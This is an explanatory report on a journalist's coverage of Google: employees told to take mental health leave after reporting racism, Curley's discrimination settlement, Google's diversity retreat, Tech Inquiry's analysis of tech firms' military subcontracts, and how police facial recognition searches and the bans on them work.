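Several sources gave their names. Benjamin Cruz, an instructional designer at Google Cloud, reported a colleague for saying that Cruz's skin was darker than she expected. Human resources recommended medical leave and then a move to another job. Cruz took the leave, applied for other positions at Google, got none of them and quit. Claire Stapleton, the walkout organizer, said she had complained about her demotion and was advised to try mindfulness, then to take leave. Gebru told NBC that she responded to such suggestions by saying that she already had friends, hobbies and a therapist, and that none of them could fix a hostile workplace.

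Taking leave could also damage an employee's career. Some employees came back to new managers who had not known them long enough to judge their work, and Google tied raises and promotions to those managers' reviews. A well-meant suggestion to take leave could therefore lead to someone missing a promotion, even if nobody intended to retaliate.

Google said that it investigated every complaint "rigorously" and acted against employees who broke its rules. It declined to comment on several of the individual allegations, but said its benefits team would work with anyone who wanted to explore leave. Barry Stanton, an employment lawyer, told IT Pro that asking complainants to go on leave would probably make them feel more victimized, but that directing a highly stressed employee to an assistance program might be appropriate. The damaging allegation is therefore that Google referred employees instead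 of investigating their complaints. Cruz's case is an example if, as Cruz alleged, Google did nothing about the colleague.

Most coverage had treated Gebru's case as a fight over research that threatened an important product. But in the March story, Cruz and Curley, who had published no such research, described a similar response to their complaints. If all these accounts are accurate, Gebru's trouble with Google began before the paper and was partly an ordinary workplace problem. The paper still mattered, because the order to withdraw it started the final dispute. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper", and said that ethics researchers inside companies needed labor and whistleblower protections.

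The radio station KQED invited Glaser to discuss the findings with Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post. In its summary of *Google Advised Mental Health Leave to Employees Who Called Out Racism*, the station, rather than Glaser, calls the suggestions of counseling and leave "irrelevant to their complaints".

### What the anonymous accounts support

The March sources are most convincing about what human resources told them, because they came from different parts of Google, including cloud computing, AI research, recruiting and YouTube, and described the same odd response. They may have compared stories, though. One anonymous employee said the suggestion hadn't shocked her because she "had heard it before", which also suggests that the practice was well known.

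Motive is much harder to establish this way. In May 2020, seven people agreed on why Google had ended Sojourn. They could know from their own work that the course had stopped and that colleagues had moved to other jobs, but they were inferring the reason unless they took part in the decision or saw messages about it. Damore's lawsuit made their inference plausible, but Google's claim that it wanted training it could use worldwide was also plausible.

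The interviews also could not establish how often Google sent complainants to therapy. One man told NBC that he could think of ten people who had gone on mental health leave in the past year, according to Jewish Business News' *Google told workers to get mental health in response to complaints* (2021). Some of those ten may have been among NBC's other sources. People who found leave helpful, or whose complaints Google resolved, also had less reason to talk to a reporter. Estimating a rate would require the total number of complaints and the share in which human resources suggested leave and never investigated, which Google knew but NBC did not.

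### Curley's lawsuit

Courts can force a company to hand over such records. Fortune's *Not Googly enough* (2022) reported that Curley sued in March 2022, alleging that Google steered Black employees into "dead-end jobs" with low pay. Other former employees joined, and the case became a class action for more than 4,000 Black employees who worked in California and New York between 2017 and 2023. According to Courthouse News' *Black Google workers one step closer to $50 million settlement* (2025), both sides exchanged workforce data and personnel records, and each hired experts to analyze pay, job titles and performance reviews.

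They settled before a trial could test the experts' findings. Google agreed to pay $50 million, an average of at most $12,500 per class member before legal fees, though individual amounts depend on each person's claim. The court gave final approval in May 2026. Google did not admit liability and said it strongly disagreed that it had treated anyone improperly, Newsday reported.

The settlement makes Curley's broader allegations harder to dismiss as one former recruiter's grievance, but it doesn't establish that they were true, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The suit was mainly about hiring, pay and promotion, so it provides little evidence about other parts of the NBC stories, such as why Sojourn ended or how often human resources suggested therapy. One term, which comes close to addressing the March complaints, requires Google to keep channels open for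 three years for concerns about pay, job level and performance reviews, and to investigate what employees report.

Google has settled other discrimination claims. In February 2021 it agreed to pay $3.8 million over alleged bias against women and Asian engineers in pay and hiring. In 2022 a judge approved a $118 million settlement for more than 15,000 women, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Judge grants final approval to $118M settlement* (2022), an announcement by the women's lawyers. Fidelity's *Google to pay $28 million to settle claims* covers a 2025 case in which the plaintiff said the company favored white and Asian employees. These cases show that complaints about pay and job levels extended far beyond Glaser's sources, but they don't establish how much of the difference in pay was due to discrimination.

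### Google's retreat from diversity goals

In February 2025 Google told employees that it would drop its hiring targets for underrepresented groups. It also removed a line about its commitment to diversity from its annual report to investors. Google said that as a federal contractor it was reviewing its programs in light of court decisions and executive orders (Liedtke, 2025, *Google scraps diversity hiring goals*). President Trump had just threatened contractors with penalties for diversity programs that his administration considered illegal.

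Google scaled back its diversity efforts under conservative pressure in 2025, this time giving the executive orders as a reason, but this doesn't prove that the employees were right about Sojourn. In 2025 Google faced a government that could impose large penalties, while the alleged threat in 2018 was criticism and private lawsuits. Google had also expanded its efforts in between. After Floyd's death, Pichai set a goal of raising the share of leaders from underrepresented groups by 30% by 2025. The share of Black leaders rose from 2.6% in 2020 to 5.1% in 2024, and that of Hispanic leaders from 3.7% to 4.3%. Google seems to have responded to whatever pressure was strongest at the time rather than retreated steadily.

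The Justice Department has reportedly used the False Claims Act to demand documents from Google about its diversity practices, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Reportedly Using False Claims Act to Scrutinize Federal Contractor DEI Practices*. The act lets the government recover three times its losses from contractors that make false claims. Deloitte, a consulting firm, agreed in August 2026 to pay $21.5 million in a case under the department's new initiative, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deloitte Agrees to Pay $21.5M to Resolve Alleged Employment Discrimination Violations* (2026).

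Outsiders are losing the figures they would need to check employees' claims. Google did not publish a diversity report in 2025, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025), and the latest one in the company's own list, *Reports*, is from 2024. In July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to scrap the rule that had required large employers to report the race and sex of their workers since 1966. Its chair argued that the reports could push companies to justify discrimination in the name of diversity, according to Olson's *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting* (2026). Without those reports, journalists will depend more on lawsuits and on employees willing to talk.

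## Government contracts and facial recognition

In July 2020 Glaser published a story that relied mainly on public records rather than employees' accounts. The designer Laura Kalbag, who excerpted the story on her blog and credits it to Glaser, gives NBC's headline as "Thousands of contracts highlight quiet ties between Big Tech and U.S. military". The data came from Tech Inquiry, a nonprofit run by Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had left Google in 2018 to protest its planned censored search engine for China.

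Tech Inquiry analyzed more than 30 million government contracts from the previous five years, according to *New report alleges deep co-operation between Microsoft, Google, Amazon and US military* (Smith, 2020), The Independent's account of the NBC story. The customers included the Defense Department, the FBI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Bureau of Prisons. Microsoft had thousands of subcontracts, and Amazon and Google had several hundred each. Many were for cloud storage, databases and administrative services. Google told NBC that it was proud to work with federal agencies on projects consistent with its AI Principles.

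In the story, Glaser also quoted Meredith Whittaker, the walkout organizer, who said that companies market such work to their own staff much as they do to the public, for example by describing a surveillance program as disaster relief. Poulson (2020), in *The Tech Companies Building Weapons for War*, similarly told other tech workers that they often get projects "with little visibility into the intended uses". Employees could learn from the public records in this story who was buying their work, whereas in Glaser's other Google stories they were the ones informing the public about the company.

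### How Tech Inquiry found the contracts

Tech Inquiry's own report, *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020), had a different emphasis from Glaser's story. Poulson wrote it to rebut a general and several executives who had portrayed Google's refusal to build weapons as disloyal and as part of a dangerous split between the industry and the Pentagon. He argued that most large technology companies were working for the government as usual.

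Poulson first requested contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies were slow, redacted heavily and often did not respond, so he turned to the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's public database of contract awards. He ranked companies by their direct contracts with 26 agencies between January 2016 and early July 2020.

Technology companies often sell through resellers and defense contractors instead of contracting directly with the government, and the database then lists the intermediary as the vendor. To find these awards, which he calls subcontracts, Poulson searched award descriptions for company and product names such as "google", "azure" and "govcloud". He checked the results by hand and estimated how much of each award had gone to the technology company.

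| Company | Subcontracts found | Main intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6,860 | Dell, CDW, Insight Enterprises, Minburn Technology Group |
| Amazon | 477 | Four Points Technology, JHC Technology, ECS Federal |
| Google | 384 | Daston, DLT Solutions, Eyak Technology, Dnutch Associates |
| Facebook | 172 | Chaise Management Group, Sage Communications, ZilYen |
| Nvidia | 163 | General Dynamics Mission Systems, Iron Bow, FCN, DH Technologies |
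| Palantir | 26 | i3 Federal, Pat V. Mack, Sava Workforce Solutions, Affigent |
| Anduril | 0 | None |

Amazon's position changed most. It had many cloud contracts with the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, but it had looked like a minor contractor because almost all of them went through intermediaries. Facebook had many advertising contracts, a very different business from military software.

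Palantir and Anduril, the companies best known for embracing military work, ranked well below Hewlett Packard and its affiliates, IBM, Microsoft and Dell. Breaking Defense's *Silicon Valley Giants — Not Start-Ups — Dominate DoD Tech $$* (2020) drew the same conclusion from the data and added that subcontracting creates "a false sense of distance" between a company's commercial and military sides.

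### Reading a contract record

Of Microsoft's 6,860 subcontracts, 6,417 were not for cloud services, and Poulson's search terms included "windows licenses". An office software license and a drone surveillance system would each count as one contract. The total is good evidence that Microsoft sold widely to the government, but it is a poor measure of how much surveillance or weapons technology the company supplied.

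Dollar values are also hard to interpret because a record can give the amount the government has committed, the value including options it has already used, and the maximum if it uses every option. The original record for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract, listed a commitment of zero and a maximum of $10 billion. Google stopped pursuing the contract in 2018, Microsoft won it in 2019, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2021.

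Poulson ranked companies within each agency on all three measures and kept each company's best rank. IBM came second, third and 19th at Customs and Border Protection, so he counted it as second. This method makes the rankings less dependent on any one unreliable figure, but tends to overstate a company's importance. The underlying data also has many errors. Poulson cites a 2017 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, that less than 1% of awards were fully consistent.

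The search could also miss important contracts. In Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020), Poulson says that Google worked on Project Maven through ECS Federal and that the federal procurement records for it do not mention Google. A search for "google" would have missed the contract that started the dispute. The search could miss classified work too. In a summary published by Brown University's Watson Institute, Gonzalez cites an estimate of at least $28 billion in military and intelligence awards to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company between 2018 and 2022. Gonzalez writes that the true figure is probably much higher because many of the largest known contracts are missing from public databases.

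Even an accurate record shows little about how a product is used. The JEDI entry described computing services to support "business and mission operations", which could cover anything from payroll to planning air strikes. Poulson told NBC that such descriptions often look "very vanilla and mundane" and that only the contract itself shows how a company would customize its product. The contract still wouldn't show that anyone used the product. Peter Dixon, whose company helps others sell technology to the military, told Breaking Defense that products "rarely make it" from prototype to soldiers in the field.

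Reporters still struggle to get the contracts themselves. The Intercept (2026) had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act for more than 400 pages of documents about the military's contracts with the AI company Anthropic and its main competitors. By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon had already fallen out publicly.

### How a police face search works

The price of a contract can be just as misleading. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, built an app on Rekognition, an image analysis service that Amazon sells through its cloud business. The Register (2018) reported that the app cost about $400 to develop and $6 to $12 a month to run. Deputies could use it to compare any image with the county's 300,000 stored faces, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. A ranking by contract value would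 put this system near the bottom.

In a typical search, the software finds a face in a photograph or video frame and measures features such as the distance between the eyes. It turns the measurements into a numerical template and compares that with templates made from mugshots, driver's licenses or immigration photos, as Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* explains. The software returns possible matches with similarity scores, and officers have to decide whether any of them is the right person.

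A low minimum confidence score gives police more leads but also more innocent suspects. Amazon said publicly that it would be irresponsible for police to accept matches below 99% confidence, but it recommended that one department set no minimum, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

Small error rates also add up in a large database. If software wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of photos of different people, a search of 300,000 faces would return about 30 wrong people. When the error rate is higher for Black women, innocent Black women are more likely to become suspects, even if officers treat every match the same way. Gebru co-wrote a 2018 study that found such gaps in commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photo.

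The ACLU tested Rekognition that year by searching for members of Congress among 25,000 arrest photos, and the software wrongly matched some of them. Jacob Snow, an ACLU lawyer, told ScheerPost (2018) that the test copied the way police used the software. The test couldn't establish how often police searches go wrong, because that depends on the match score an agency accepts and the quality of its photos.

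### Glaser on biometrics

Glaser's fullest first-person comments on the subject came before that debate, in the 2017 Science Friday radio interview *How To Make Spoof-Proof Biometric Security*. The program was mainly about how to stop people from fooling fingerprint and face scanners, but Glaser was more concerned with what companies and the police would do with scanners that worked. She pointed out that a face isn't private like a password, because anyone can see it.

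She said that Illinois and Texas had consent laws for facial recognition but most states did not, which left the technology open to "such a wide range of uses, from advertisers to law enforcement". Police could match a photo to records about a person "whether or not those records are correct". Asked if people could opt out, she said there was no universal way and added, "unless you wear a mask all the time, I wish you luck". She also said she had reported the previous year on a company whose ear-recognition system some police departments in Washington State were apparently testing.

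Her concern about weak rules had good support. Georgetown Law's *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016) reported that police face recognition networks covered more than 117 million adults and that their use was almost completely unregulated. Glaser did not mention error rates that differ by race or sex.

On If Then, she and Oremus interviewed Brian Brackeen, the chief executive of the facial recognition company Kairos, who opposed selling the technology to police. Slate's *The Surveillance State's Eyes at the U.S. Border* says they asked him why, and which uses he considered appropriate. Brackeen also had a company to promote, and Axios' *CEO of facial-recognition company calls police use "irresponsible"* (2018) noted that Kairos was raising money when he published an op-ed on the subject, though he said the timing was unrelated. In March 2019 the hosts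 interviewed two researchers who had found that the US government trained facial recognition software on photos of immigrants, children and dead prisoners, according to Slate's *Livestreaming A Massacre* (2019).

That July, Glaser (2019) explained in Slate how Facebook's system differed from Amazon's Rekognition. Rekognition's customers, such as police departments, supplied their own databases of faces. Facebook already had its users' photos, and its software improved as users confirmed or rejected its tagging suggestions. A limit on police purchases of Rekognition would therefore not affect the faces Facebook had collected. Slate's archive lists another of her articles from ten days later, under a headline, possibly written by an editor, stating that police were not ready for Amazon's facial recognition but were using its doorbell cameras.

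In November 2020 Glaser and Poulson were on the same conference program. The Centre for Investigative Journalism's *Opening the Black Box* (2020) lists a presentation by Poulson, followed by a panel discussion. The organizers asked what "journalists and their allies" could do to investigate such technology. The data for Glaser's contracts story, published four months earlier, had come from a campaigner against some of this work. Appearing with a source does not make the story unreliable, especially as Tech Inquiry had published its data for others to check.

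### The arguments over police use

Police have defended facial recognition as a tool for specific investigations. One representative said the use of Rekognition was "not mass surveillance or untargeted surveillance" but gave no data on whether it had led to arrests, according to TechRadar's *Amazon facial recognition tech is being used by US police departments*. In a statement quoted by the Cato Institute, Amazon argued that life would be worse if governments outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. In AFP's *San Francisco ban highlights facial recognition fears* (2019), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said a ban could even harm privacy by preventing software from replacing people who watch surveillance cameras.

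Civil liberties groups object to facial recognition both when it matches the wrong person and when it matches the right one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that police recently released a Tennessee grandmother who had spent nearly six months in jail because of a wrong match. She was white, though most known victims of such errors have not been. Some defenders of the technology reply that good software now has negligible differences in accuracy by race and sex.

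Better accuracy doesn't resolve the second objection, that police could track people who have done nothing wrong. The ACLU warned that officers with body cameras could record who attended a protest. Reason's *Is Facial Recognition a Useful Public Safety Tool or Something Sinister?* describes a woman in Moscow who obtained a report on herself from a data seller. It listed 300 camera sightings and correctly predicted her home and workplace. More accurate software makes such a report more useful to a government that wants to find its critics. Searching for one suspect, with other evidence required before an arrest, is therefore much easier to defend than scanning everyone who passes a camera.

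### City bans and their limits

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban government use of facial recognition, after an 8–1 vote. City agencies could not use the technology or information from other systems that relied on it, according to The Appeal's *San Francisco bans government use of facial recognition technology*. But Fortune (2019) reported that the ban did not cover private companies or stop them from sharing camera footage with police during an investigation.

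In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's killing, the largest vendors, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, also stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to police, though police could still buy it from other companies. That month the ACLU released documents indicating that Microsoft had been pitching the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration since at least 2017, according to a later Science Friday program.

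By 2025, police were finding ways around existing limits on facial recognition. In May, The Washington Post (2025) reported that New Orleans police had secretly used live facial recognition cameras. The city council later considered allowing real-time use, and the program kept sending automatic alerts to state police and federal authorities after its official pause, according to Reason's *New Orleans City Council Considers Ordinance To Adopt Real-Time Facial Recognition Technology*.

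The Marshall Project (2025) described another workaround, a tool called Track that identifies people by body size and other features instead of the face, so rules written for facial recognition may not apply. It also reported that Milwaukee police were considering trading 2.5 million jail booking photos for search licenses worth $24,000, or about a cent per photo. City officials said police would use the searches only in ongoing investigations and not to establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. A reporter who looked only at the city's spending could miss the deal because the city would give photos instead of money.
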